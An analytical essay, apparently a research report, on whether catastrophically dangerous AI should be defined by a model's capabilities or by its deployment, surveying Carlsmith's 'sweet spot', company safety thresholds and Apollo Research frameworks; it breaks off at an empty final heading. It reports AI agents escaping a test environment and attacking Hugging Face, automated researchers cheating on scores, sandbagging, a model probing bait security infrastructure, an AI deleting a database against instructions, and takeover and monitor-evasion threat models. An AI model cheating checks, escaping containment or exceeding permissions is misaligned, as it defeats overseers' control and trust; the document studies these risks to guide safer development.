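# Model-level and system-level definitions of catastrophically dangerous AI

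## When AI can help alignment research without being able to cause a catastrophe

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Part of it examines how training shapes an AI's motivations and how a developer could tell a well-meaning AI from one that is only pretending to be. Another part covers the AI's immediate surroundings, including oversight, monitoring and limits on what the AI can access. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* uses the term in this sense and excludes efforts to protect the wider world from rogue AI, such as improving cybersecurity everywhere.

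Many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI to do much of the alignment research. They depend on a window in AI development when AI can greatly help with this research but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. The window closes when AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. Where that point lies depends on whether "dangerous" applies to a trained model by itself or to the model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and number of copies.

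### Why developers want AI to do the research

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones, so development can speed up as the models improve. In a later essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith argues that if AI drives this loop while alignment work is left to humans, who are slow and scarce, the humans will probably run out of time. They might still have enough time if alignment turns out to need little labour, or if society slows AI development considerably.

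OpenAI already uses AI agents, which work through tasks in steps with the help of tools, in its own research. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It points out that such a system could also be an alignment researcher, but it does not assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

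OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was blunter in a companion essay, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found something circular in Pachocki's position, because his strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences against the danger that smarter models create. His argument avoids this circularity only if AI that can build the defences arrives before the AI that the defences must stop.

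Current models can do some alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with feedback from a weaker one, a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. Each copy had a place to run code, and they shared a forum, a code store and a server that scored their ideas. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The nine copies reached 0.97 after five further days, for about $18,000. However, their best method gave no statistically significant gain on a production model, and some copies tried to cheat, for instance by skipping the teacher.

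By August 2026, Anthropic was using automated researchers to work on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. A monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. All ten problems had a score to improve, which most alignment problems lack. Carlsmith cares about a more demanding milestone, AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

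An AI that can help with alignment research would probably know a good deal about how its developers train, test and monitor AI, and might write much of the code for doing so. If it could also disempower humanity, its developers would have to trust it before using it, but they need the research to learn how to build AI they can trust. Carlsmith counts this among the three core objections to using AI for alignment research, and he quotes Leahy and colleagues, who call it an "ordering error". The usual answer is to use AI in the window where it can help with the research but would fail if it tried to take over, so that developers do not need to trust it. Such an AI could still ruin the research if it had bad motives, by sabotaging it or deliberately doing weak work, but humanity would survive and could notice the problem.

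Carlsmith thinks that AIs able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do alignment research at top human level, so someone will probably have had AIs that can do this research for at least some time before any loss of control. This is weaker support than it seems for a window in which AI can help with alignment research but can't cause a catastrophe, because an AI might gain the ability to take over months before it acts, and research from those months falls outside the window.

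### The sweet spot and its two conditions

Carlsmith's name for the window is the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". He defines it as a zone of capability development "(and safety progress)" in which two things hold:

1. Frontier AIs, meaning the most advanced of their time, are "capable enough to radically improve the security factors", provided that "relevant actors can succeed at eliciting these capabilities".
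2. "Disempowering humanity is not an option for these AIs", and here Carlsmith adds a qualification: "given our efforts to restrict their options in this respect". He calls such efforts "countermeasures".

The security factors are society's abilities to develop new levels of AI capability safely, to track and forecast the risk, and to hold development back when safety requires it. The first condition therefore covers more than alignment research. Carlsmith notes that different factors might have different sweet spots. For example, AI might become good enough to help with international coordination before it can help with alignment. He also assumes, as part of the condition, that developers devote large amounts of computing power to the work, but he does not say how much.

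Carlsmith specifies in a footnote that a takeover is "not an option" when the AIs have no option for disempowering humanity that would succeed with non-trivial probability. A takeover can therefore be physically possible, as long as its chance of success is trivial. The condition can also hold because the AIs are not the sort of agents that make and carry out plans.

The second condition already refers to more than the model. The same frontier model could be inside the sweet spot if its developer monitors every action it takes and ordinary software is hard to break into, but outside it if nobody monitors the model and software is easy to break into. Carlsmith accepts this. He writes that better countermeasures expand the sweet spot, and that AIs inside it may lack the option of takeover only because of those countermeasures.

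In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith treats an AI's options as the product of its capabilities, its environment and its picture of the world. He also separates two thresholds. AIs meet the "vulnerability condition" when they would have a real chance of succeeding at rogue behaviour if nobody actively tried to restrict their options. They reach "vulnerability to motivations" when they have that chance despite such efforts, so that safety depends at least partly on the AIs not wanting to use it. The sweet spot ends when AIs reach the second threshold for disempowerment on a global scale. An AI can pass the first threshold and stay in the sweet spot for as long as the restrictions work.

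Carlsmith's diagrams plot progress along a single line called "AI capability". When he introduced the line, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he said that it stands for the power of frontier systems, including both their capabilities and "what sorts of affordances they are given". Affordances are an AI's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. On this reading, a developer who connects an existing model to the internet moves it up the line without training it further, even though the diagrams make the edge look like a level that a model reaches through training.

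If the developer disconnects the model again, the diagrams don't show which of two things has changed. Disconnecting it could count as removing an affordance, which moves the AI down the line, or as adding a countermeasure, which moves the boundary up. The distance between the AI and the boundary is the same either way, so the choice hardly matters for judging safety at that moment. It matters a lot for judging whether the *model* has crossed the boundary, because the model moves back only under the first reading.

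A reader commented on *AI for AI safety* that safety depends on much besides capability, and that the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one a real company would deploy safely. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated schemes but had chosen simplicity. That is reasonable for a toy model, and he had said in footnotes that capability has many dimensions. He warned more recently, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that thinking too much in terms of one-dimensional capability can mislead, since narrower, less agentic or more short-sighted AIs might provide many of the same benefits with less danger.

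If society can manage only a limited slowdown, Carlsmith suggests that the sweet spot is a good time for it, because capable AI can then use the extra time for research. To follow this advice, a developer has to know how to recognise the edge of the sweet spot. Carlsmith is also sceptical of plans to race ahead and slow down at the last moment, and such plans deserve more scepticism if nobody has decided what should trigger the slowdown. Some critics deny that any sweet spot exists, and Carlsmith also describes a riskier zone beyond it, where safety depends on the AIs' motives.

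### Models, systems and catastrophes

A *model* is a trained network, made up of its architecture and its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can copy the model and run it anywhere. Each running copy is an *instance*. A *system* is a model together with what surrounds it in use, such as prompts, software, tools, permissions and safeguards, though other authors divide it more finely. When people say that "an AI" is dangerous, they can mean any of these. Carlsmith tentatively suggests counting each copy of a set of weights as a separate AI. On that count, a model could be harmless as one AI but dangerous as ten thousand AIs with the same weights.

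*Catastrophe* here mainly means loss of control. Carlsmith uses that term for an outcome in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, humans and better-behaved AIs fail to correct this, and the rogue AIs end up with most of the power in the world, leaving people dead or without a say in what happens. This could happen even if many AIs with different aims went rogue separately and kept competing with one another afterwards.

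Carlsmith arranges these scenarios by how much power the AIs seized and how much people had already given them. At one extreme, an AI that a laboratory keeps in a high-security environment and uses only for safety tests escapes and takes over. At the other, AIs already run the companies, courts, governments and armies when they go rogue. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power as a loss of control, but he points out that it makes later rogue behaviour more effective. For example, an AI that does most of a laboratory's security work can sabotage that security more easily. Nearly all the danger near the first extreme comes from what the model can do, while a large share near the second comes from the power people have given it.

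The second kind of catastrophe is large-scale misuse, in which people use AI to do enormous harm, such as by engineering a pathogen. A human provides the intention, so it matters who can access the model and what it will do for them. Kahn reports that Pachocki sees misuse and autonomous misbehaviour starting to become harder to distinguish as agents work on their own for longer.

With these terms, the two ways of defining a catastrophically dangerous AI fit on a line each:

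- **Model-level:** model *m* is dangerous if its capabilities pass a threshold.
- **System-level:** model *m* in deployment *d* is dangerous if the chance of catastrophe passes a threshold.

The deployment *d* covers everything about how and where the model runs: its tools and permissions, its autonomy (how much it does between human decisions), the number of instances, the safeguards and the setting. The model-level threshold is a level of ability, which testers can try to measure before anyone deploys the model. The system-level threshold is a probability, which nobody can estimate without some account of how the catastrophe would happen. Each model is classified once under the model-level definition, but separately for each deployment under the system-level definition.

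### One model in three settings

Consider a single hypothetical model, somewhat better than today's at research and at hacking, with the same weights throughout. Its developer might run it in any of these settings:

- **(a)** One instance answers questions. It has no tools, and its only effect on the world is the text that a person reads.
- **(b)** One hundred agents run experiments in a closed computing cluster. They write and execute code and share results, but have no authorised connection to the outside.
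- **(c)** One hundred thousand agents work with internet access and the right to change training code, including the code that will produce the next model.

Anthropic's experiment with nine copies is a small version of setting (b). It shows that usefulness also depends on deployment, so the same question arises at the lower end of the window as at the upper end. Without somewhere to run code and a server to score the results, the copies could have proposed methods but could not have found out which ones worked. An instance in setting (a) might give a human researcher good ideas, while a hundred agents in (b) could carry out a research programme.

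Whether the cluster in (b) stays closed depends partly on how good the model is at getting out. A sufficiently capable model in (b) may therefore have some of the affordances of (c), even if its permissions don't grant them. Kahn reports that in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

There is a decent case that the model is equally dangerous in all three settings. Its weights and what it knows how to do stay the same, and a developer, or a thief with enough computing power, could move it from (a) to (c) without further training. The case against is that an instance in (a) has to work through whoever reads its answers, while the agents in (c) can act on the internet directly and alter their own successors. But several things change at once between the settings, including the number of copies, the tools, the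 permissions and the connection to the outside. Even someone who is sure that (c) is more dangerous than (a) still has to explain which of these changes makes it so.

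## Danger as a capability of the model

A model-level definition classifies a model before anyone has chosen a setting for it, so it avoids comparing the three settings. The leading AI companies already take roughly this approach in published policies, which name abilities a future model might have and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the independent model evaluator METR, lists twelve developers with such a policy.

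### From a threat scenario to a duty

The method begins with how a catastrophe might happen. Suppose a small group wants to shut down a country's hospitals by attacking their computers. The group would have to find unpatched flaws, write code to exploit them, get past several layers of defence and avoid notice for long enough to do damage. Some of these steps are hard today without rare experts, so a model that could carry out the hard ones would make the attack much more likely. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this reasoning to define a "Critical Capability Level" as the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model must have to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths.

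OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. The harm must be plausible, and the relevant capability must be measurable. The harm must also be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be impossible to cause with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five conditions. Acting alone over long periods, replicating without human help and undermining safeguards did not, and OpenAI put them in a separate group for further research. These are some of the abilities an AI would most need for a takeover, so the method works least well for takeover, the most important catastrophe for this report.

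Testers then try to get the model to show the capabilities. They can't attack real hospitals, so they rely on proxies, such as exploiting known flaws in copies of real software, and on the judgement of experts who probe the model. Because models keep improving between rounds of testing, Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which a model should trigger before it reaches the level itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better software around the model may draw out more later. OpenAI has sometimes counted a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

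Companies respond differently when a model reaches a dangerous capability level. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model at its "High" level. At "Critical", it also requires them during development, and commits to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its levels. If a model does reach one, the company has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, and at a critical level it supports that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

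Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) links thresholds to duties more loosely. For each threshold, Anthropic describes the strong safety argument that every frontier developer should have to make, but adds that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally. This is a retreat from its first policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

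OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model with safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the test material in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While attacking these, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. In sessions led by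 experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. By the release, OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

### What the thresholds assume about use

Much of the thresholds' wording concerns things outside the model. For example, OpenAI uses the term "zero-day", which means a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

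| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold in its table | Critical: a "tool-augmented model" can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
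| Biological weapons | AI systems can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | "low to medium resourced actors" get enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Loss of control | AI systems are "highly relied on", have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely | Tier 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework: monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control" | Without further measures, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" |

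The biological thresholds describe what particular people could do with the model's help, so whether a model crosses one depends on how skilled those people are and what else they could use. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For a further threshold on new kinds of weapon, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and asks whether a model could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists. It compares the model with the best models of 2023. The advantage of a fixed baseline is that the threshold doesn't rise as more models offer the same help.

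"Expected harm", the phrase Google DeepMind uses, depends on even more factors outside the model, including how many people would attempt an attack and how well their targets could resist it. If hospitals everywhere patched their software, a model with unchanged weights would add less expected harm and might no longer reach the level.

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks assumes that the model has tools. When the company restated the threshold in August and September 2026, it left out the word "tool-augmented", but it explained that Astra could do what the threshold describes "with the right tools and access". At its Critical level for biology, OpenAI similarly considers whether a model "can be connected to tools and equipment" that would let it make a pathogen without human help, even if nobody has connected it.

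The loss-of-control thresholds depend on how good the oversight is. Google DeepMind's threshold combines "situational awareness", which includes finding and using details of the deployment setting, with "stealth", the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". A developer could move a model back below OpenAI's Tier 3 by inventing a better monitor.

Anthropic goes furthest, openly including usage in its thresholds, which it lists under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". A model's weights alone could not meet Anthropic's misalignment threshold, which requires that people rely on the AI and give it access. The company expects this threshold to apply first to systems used heavily inside AI companies, where they could manipulate their successors' training. The hypothetical model from before could meet it in setting (c), with a hundred thousand agents and permission to change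 training code, but could hardly do so in setting (a), where it only answers questions. Large-scale automated alignment research would closely resemble setting (c).

### What it means for a model to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give reason to doubt that more careful drafting could remove these assumptions and produce a threshold about the model alone. On their account, roughly, a model has a capability to do something if, were it to "try", it would reliably succeed. They keep the quotation marks to avoid assuming that models are agents.

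Testing such a claim requires choosing a set of tasks and deciding what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin give the example of testing whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. His performance on vases from another dynasty would be evidence of this ability only if those vases were similar enough to Ming vases. Likewise, a model's performance in a test environment is evidence of what it can do in the environment where a company deploys it only if the two environments are similar enough.

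Someone also has to decide where the model stops. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, *p*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the weights. The function takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score *z*<sub>i</sub> for every token *i* in its vocabulary. Turning the scores into text takes a further procedure. A common one gives token *i* the probability

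exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*),

where the "temperature" *T* is a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely, and then picks a token at random with these probabilities. Harding and Sharadin count this procedure as a background condition of the test, along with prompts, filters and any program that runs the code the model writes. They think this fits how researchers work, since researchers vary all these things while still talking about the same model.

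On this view, a model only scores tokens. To attack a browser, it needs software that picks tokens, feeds them back in, runs the resulting code and returns the error messages. Model *m* can attack browsers if it reliably succeeds in at least one set-up, and can't if it fails in every set-up within a range that somebody has to choose. If the range contains only a chat window, hardly any model can attack a browser. If it contains ten thousand cooperating agents and a month of computing time, a claim about what the model can do is really about a very large system.

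Google DeepMind chooses to test with whatever software and inference compute (computing power for running the model) seem appropriate to cover "systems that will likely be produced with the model". This requires the company to predict what other people will build. It acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than it puts into testing for it, and concludes that its evaluations should be conservative.

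The word "tried" also complicates testing, because a model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, may have refused, or may have underperformed on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI's framework provides for testing methods that overcome sandbagging, or else for a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. Refusals are easier to deal with, because a developer can switch off some safeguards for the test. OpenAI measured Astra's cyber abilities with the access it gives to defenders under a programme called Daybreak Blue. The default version of Astra would presumably have scored lower despite having the same underlying abilities.

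Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do *using* it. Inexperienced programmers, for example, might be able to create malware with a model that could not create malware itself. The biological thresholds for novices concern what people can do using a model. Harding and Sharadin also separate general abilities from abilities on a particular occasion. A baseball player who can hit home runs may not be able to hit one off the next pitch. Similarly, the hypothetical model has the same general ability to hack in settings (a) and (c), but it has the chance to use that ability directly only in (c).

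### Reasons to draw the line at the model anyway

A definition based on a model's capabilities can be the most useful one available even if it depends on the test set-up. One reason is that a copied model keeps its abilities but loses the permissions and monitoring of the original system. Google DeepMind gives this as its reason for guarding weights, since people who steal them, or download them after an open release, may be able to remove the safeguards. The company makes a partial exception for AI that accelerates AI research. It considers stolen weights somewhat less valuable there because it expects the gains to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows".

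Danger can also arise before release. OpenAI restricted its work with Astra while the model was still in development, and Axios describes several incidents in which unreleased models escaped from the environments where companies were testing them. A rule that applied only after launch would not have covered any of these cases. But a test run is also a kind of deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had machines, tools and a way out of the test environment, so a system-level definition would have covered them if it counted test environments as settings. These cases are therefore evidence against rules that start at release, but they do little to show whether a definition should apply to models or to systems.

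The practical argument is stronger. One model may end up in thousands of products and internal projects, and nobody can assess them all in advance. If tests show that the model lacks a dangerous capability under any realistic conditions, the developer can clear every deployment at once with respect to that capability. This would suit alignment research, because a laboratory could give such a model whatever access the research needed. Some laws act even earlier and use the amount of computing power used in training as a stand-in for capability, which requires no tests of the model.

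The weakness of this definition is that showing a model is not dangerous requires an upper bound on its abilities, while a test gives a lower bound. A developer can narrow the gap by testing harder and leaving a safety margin. The margin can be large for a model far below the threshold, but it is small for a model close to it, where the decision is most difficult.

A threshold is also much less informative to a developer once a model has passed it. If "over the Critical threshold" meant "catastrophically dangerous", OpenAI would have knowingly offered a catastrophically dangerous AI to the public in September 2026. OpenAI judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Even setting the safeguards aside, its definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, far short of disempowering humanity. Astra's rating is therefore weak evidence that the window for AI-assisted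 alignment research has closed. It is better evidence that developers deciding how to use the model can no longer rely on it being unable to carry out a serious cyberattack.

### Phishing and what a model cannot know

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to defining danger as a capability of the model. In a 2024 essay, "AI safety is not a model property", they argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people will use it.

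Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. Language models can write persuasive phishing emails, but the email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The malicious part is the file, which the attacker never has to show the model. The model therefore cannot distinguish the attacker from an office worker chasing a late colleague, and it could not reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refused to write emails at all. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for instance in the services that scan email.

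Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, replied that safety is *sometimes* a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Other measures belong at the system or deployment level. O'Keefe thinks that choosing the right level takes skill and that a blanket rule favoring either one is unhelpful.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly asking where one can judge safety and O'Keefe was asking where one can improve it. OpenAI's handling of Astra partly supports both. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Training the model differently produced that large gain, but Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve. OpenAI deals with those outside the model, through automated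 filters and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. The company also initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as the phishing argument implies it should, because a defender and an attacker can ask for exactly the same exploit.

The argument is also much stronger against relying on a model's good behaviour than against relying on its lack of capability. A model that writes unconvincing emails is of little use to a phisher in any context, so even someone who fully accepts the argument can use capability thresholds to clear weak models.

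### When the model supplies the intention

Narayanan and Kapoor limited their argument mainly to misuse, and it doesn't carry over to takeover in its original form. It depends on the model lacking information that the attacker has, such as what the email is for. In a takeover, the purpose would be the model's own, and the people running it would be the ones lacking information. OpenAI treats this as a separate route to harm, noting that a misaligned model with advanced cyber capabilities could cause damage without a malicious user.

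A tendency to go rogue can therefore be a property of a model, unlike a phisher's purpose. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to it, in a simulated environment with the surrounding security infrastructure as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Since the set-up was meant to be the same for both, the difference most likely comes from the models. However, a model that recognised the bait would also have left it alone, and Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

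Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds up better than their reason for it. A model with bad motives and great skill still needs something to act on, which is why Anthropic includes reliance and access in its misalignment threshold. But the context is less fixed here than in the phishing case, because a capable agent in the closed cluster of setting (b) might gain more access, while an email can't change what the attacker attaches to it.

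A purely model-level threshold for takeover would therefore have to measure how much access a model could gain on its own when it starts with very little. None of the companies' thresholds does this directly. The closest is OpenAI's Tier 3 for loss of control, which includes the example of a model that can gain resources "against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes that part of its framework as exploratory.

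## Danger as what a system can do with its tools and access

Measuring how much access an AI could gain for itself requires separating what it can do now from what it could do later or elsewhere. In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed terms for this distinction in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. Apollo Research tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and deception.

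AI's *absolute capabilities* are all the things it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are the things it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Its *reachable capabilities* include those and also whatever it could do with affordances that it could eventually obtain from where it is now. So

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute,

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The nesting holds because each set allows for a wider range of affordances than the one before. Write *B*(*s*, *a*) for the behaviours open to system *s* with affordances *a*, and *a*<sub>0</sub> for the affordances it has now. The contextual capabilities are then *B*(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>). The reachable capabilities combine *B*(*s*, *a*) for every *a* that *s* could get to from *a*<sub>0</sub>, and the absolute capabilities combine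 it for every *a* whatsoever. A system's skill always affects what it can do with given affordances, but for reachable capabilities it also affects which affordances count.

Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the terms with examples. A trained model in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but not the contextual or reachable capability, because it can't do anything until somebody loads it. A running model that has the skill to browse the web but no internet connection has an absolute but not a contextual capability to browse. GPT-4, a model from 2023, might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability.

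The line between contextual and reachable capabilities is blurry. In the calculator case, the model already has the browser, so one could say that it can add the numbers right now, in a few steps. A more serious problem is that the definition of absolute capabilities, taken literally, allows "any hypothetical set" of affordances. That includes a missile launcher that fires whenever the model prints the word "yes", so almost every model would count as able to start a war. The term is useful only if it is limited to realistic affordances, which is the same choice of range that Harding and Sharadin's account of capabilities requires.

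With that limit, absolute capabilities roughly correspond to a model-level definition of danger. The hypothetical model from the earlier sections has the same absolute capabilities in settings (a) and (c). The match isn't exact because Sharkey and colleagues count prompts as part of the system. A model that knows little about hacking might learn to use an attack tool from a manual in its prompt, so two systems with the same weights can have different absolute capabilities.

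Contextual capabilities correspond to a narrow system-level definition, which excludes anything the AI might do to change its situation. In setting (a), they consist of writing text. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a text-only interface gives an AI indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations. Neither set of capabilities indicates how likely the AI is to use them. Sharkey and colleagues treat that likelihood separately, as the AI's *propensities*. A full system-level definition must also include propensities, because its threshold is a probability of catastrophe.

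*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "capability" to mean an action that an agent can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. Under this definition, taking away the agent's browser removes a capability, whereas under Sharkey and colleagues' definition it leaves the absolute capability intact. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) calls capabilities "inherent" if they belong to the AI and "extrinsic" if the AI acquires them through external tools.

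The difference matters when a developer argues that an AI is safe because it can't do something. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates limits that developers impose by design, such as disabling network access, from limits intrinsic to the AI. An AI may be unable today to reach the internet or to write an exploit, but somebody could give it internet access in a minute by changing a setting. The paper also counts refusals as intrinsic limits. Sharkey and colleagues classify them as propensities, which seems better because a user who tricks the model into complying shows that it already had the ability.

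### When an AI can enlarge its own access

Reachable capabilities are the hard case. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small, but if it is capable enough, it may manipulate the researchers into connecting it to the internet. In that case, its reachable capabilities were already dangerously large before anyone changed its access.

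OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face using access that OpenAI did not intend them to have.

Sharkey and colleagues plot absolute capabilities and affordances on independent axes, and they recommend more auditing as either increases. They expect the two to become linked in very capable systems, which are more attractive to thieves and more likely to be able to copy themselves out of the laboratory. Such systems may end up with more access than anyone intended.

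If they are right, the model-level and system-level definitions should mostly give the same result at both extremes of capability. A weak model is safe on either definition because it could do little harm even with generous access. An AI that can gain almost any access by persuasion or hacking is dangerous on either definition because its reachable capabilities are close to its absolute ones, whatever access it starts with. The definitions differ on the AIs in between, which could do great harm with enough access but can't get that access by themselves. Many of the AIs that developers would most like to use for alignment research are probably of this kind.

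Reachable capabilities are also difficult to test. A tester can measure contextual capabilities by reproducing the access the AI will have in use, and can get some idea of absolute capabilities by adding tools and further training. But the tester has to let the AI try to get out to learn what it can reach, and the result depends on the AI, how alert the staff are, and how well they have secured the computers. Sharkey and colleagues warn that drawing out dangerous abilities can amount to "gain-of-function" work, a term from research that makes pathogens more dangerous to study them. For models considerably larger than those of 2023, they want risk assessments before such tests and official certification for the people who run them.

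Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* proposes deployment audits, which examine the access that people plan to give an AI, and security audits, which look for ways it could gain unplanned access, including theft, leaks and its own escape. A laboratory that does only deployment audits will learn about the AI's contextual capabilities but may miss its reachable ones.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

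Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, set capabilities and propensities aside in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They agree that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but think policymakers could not use one yet. Researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, and at what level each becomes dangerous. For instance, they disagree about whether an AI that sustains itself without human help would have to be able to copy itself. They also have no agreed way to account for combinations of capabilities, such as moderate skill at both hacking and deception.

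Part of this complaint is out of date. Stix and colleagues found that the companies did not frame their thresholds in terms of loss of control, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now frame some of theirs that way. Those thresholds refer to oversight, reliance and access, however, so there is still no agreed threshold for capability alone.

Stix and colleagues focus instead on factors outside the AI that people can already see and change. One is the *deployment context*, which combines an environment with a use. An AI that transcribes archive documents for an army and an AI that helps choose targets share an environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe damage and would probably spread before people could respond. A developer should ask whether the context is high-stakes, whether a failure could cascade into other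 systems, and whether the remaining risks are a reason not to deploy the AI there at all. Their initial list of high-stakes environments contains critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. Automated alignment research would normally take place in the last of these, although some tasks might be as harmless as the army's transcription.

The other factors are affordances and *permissions*, which are what an AI is authorised to do with its affordances. For each affordance, a developer should ask whether the task needs it, what actions it would make possible and what harm could follow from each action. For each permission, the developer should ask whether it is the minimum the task needs and whether the benefit is worth the loss of human oversight. The developer should also consider whether the AI could manipulate people into granting it more of either.

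Stix and colleagues consider an AI that manages someone's email. Its makers propose to connect it to the inbox, the calendar, the internet and the user's files, and to let it read, send and delete messages and download attachments. Internet access is unnecessary because the user can supply any information the AI needs for its replies. Permission to delete is also unnecessary, since archiving clears an inbox just as well and the user can undo it. The makers can then narrow the remaining access, for example by limiting the AI to a single folder of files, showing it only which hours in the calendar are free, and requiring the user to approve each message before it goes out.

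An AI's affordances can differ from its permissions. For example, it may be able to open a social media site but lack permission to post there, or have permission to post but no connection to the site. Unless software enforces the restriction, withholding a permission is a much weaker precaution than withholding an affordance. Stix and colleagues mention an AI that was instructed not to modify the code but still had the affordance to delete an entire database, and did so.

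All this helps a developer reduce the danger, but it doesn't establish how much access is too much. The nearest thing to a threshold in the playbook is a "state of vulnerability", which society enters once an AI has, or could get for itself, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if it malfunctioned or turned out to be misaligned. The framework therefore depends on capability again, in a form close to Sharkey and colleagues' reachable capabilities. I don't think this undermines the practical advice, because a developer can remove an unnecessary internet connection without knowing how capable the AI is.

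 But nobody can judge whether the remaining access is safe without some idea of what the AI could do with it.

### What "system" has meant

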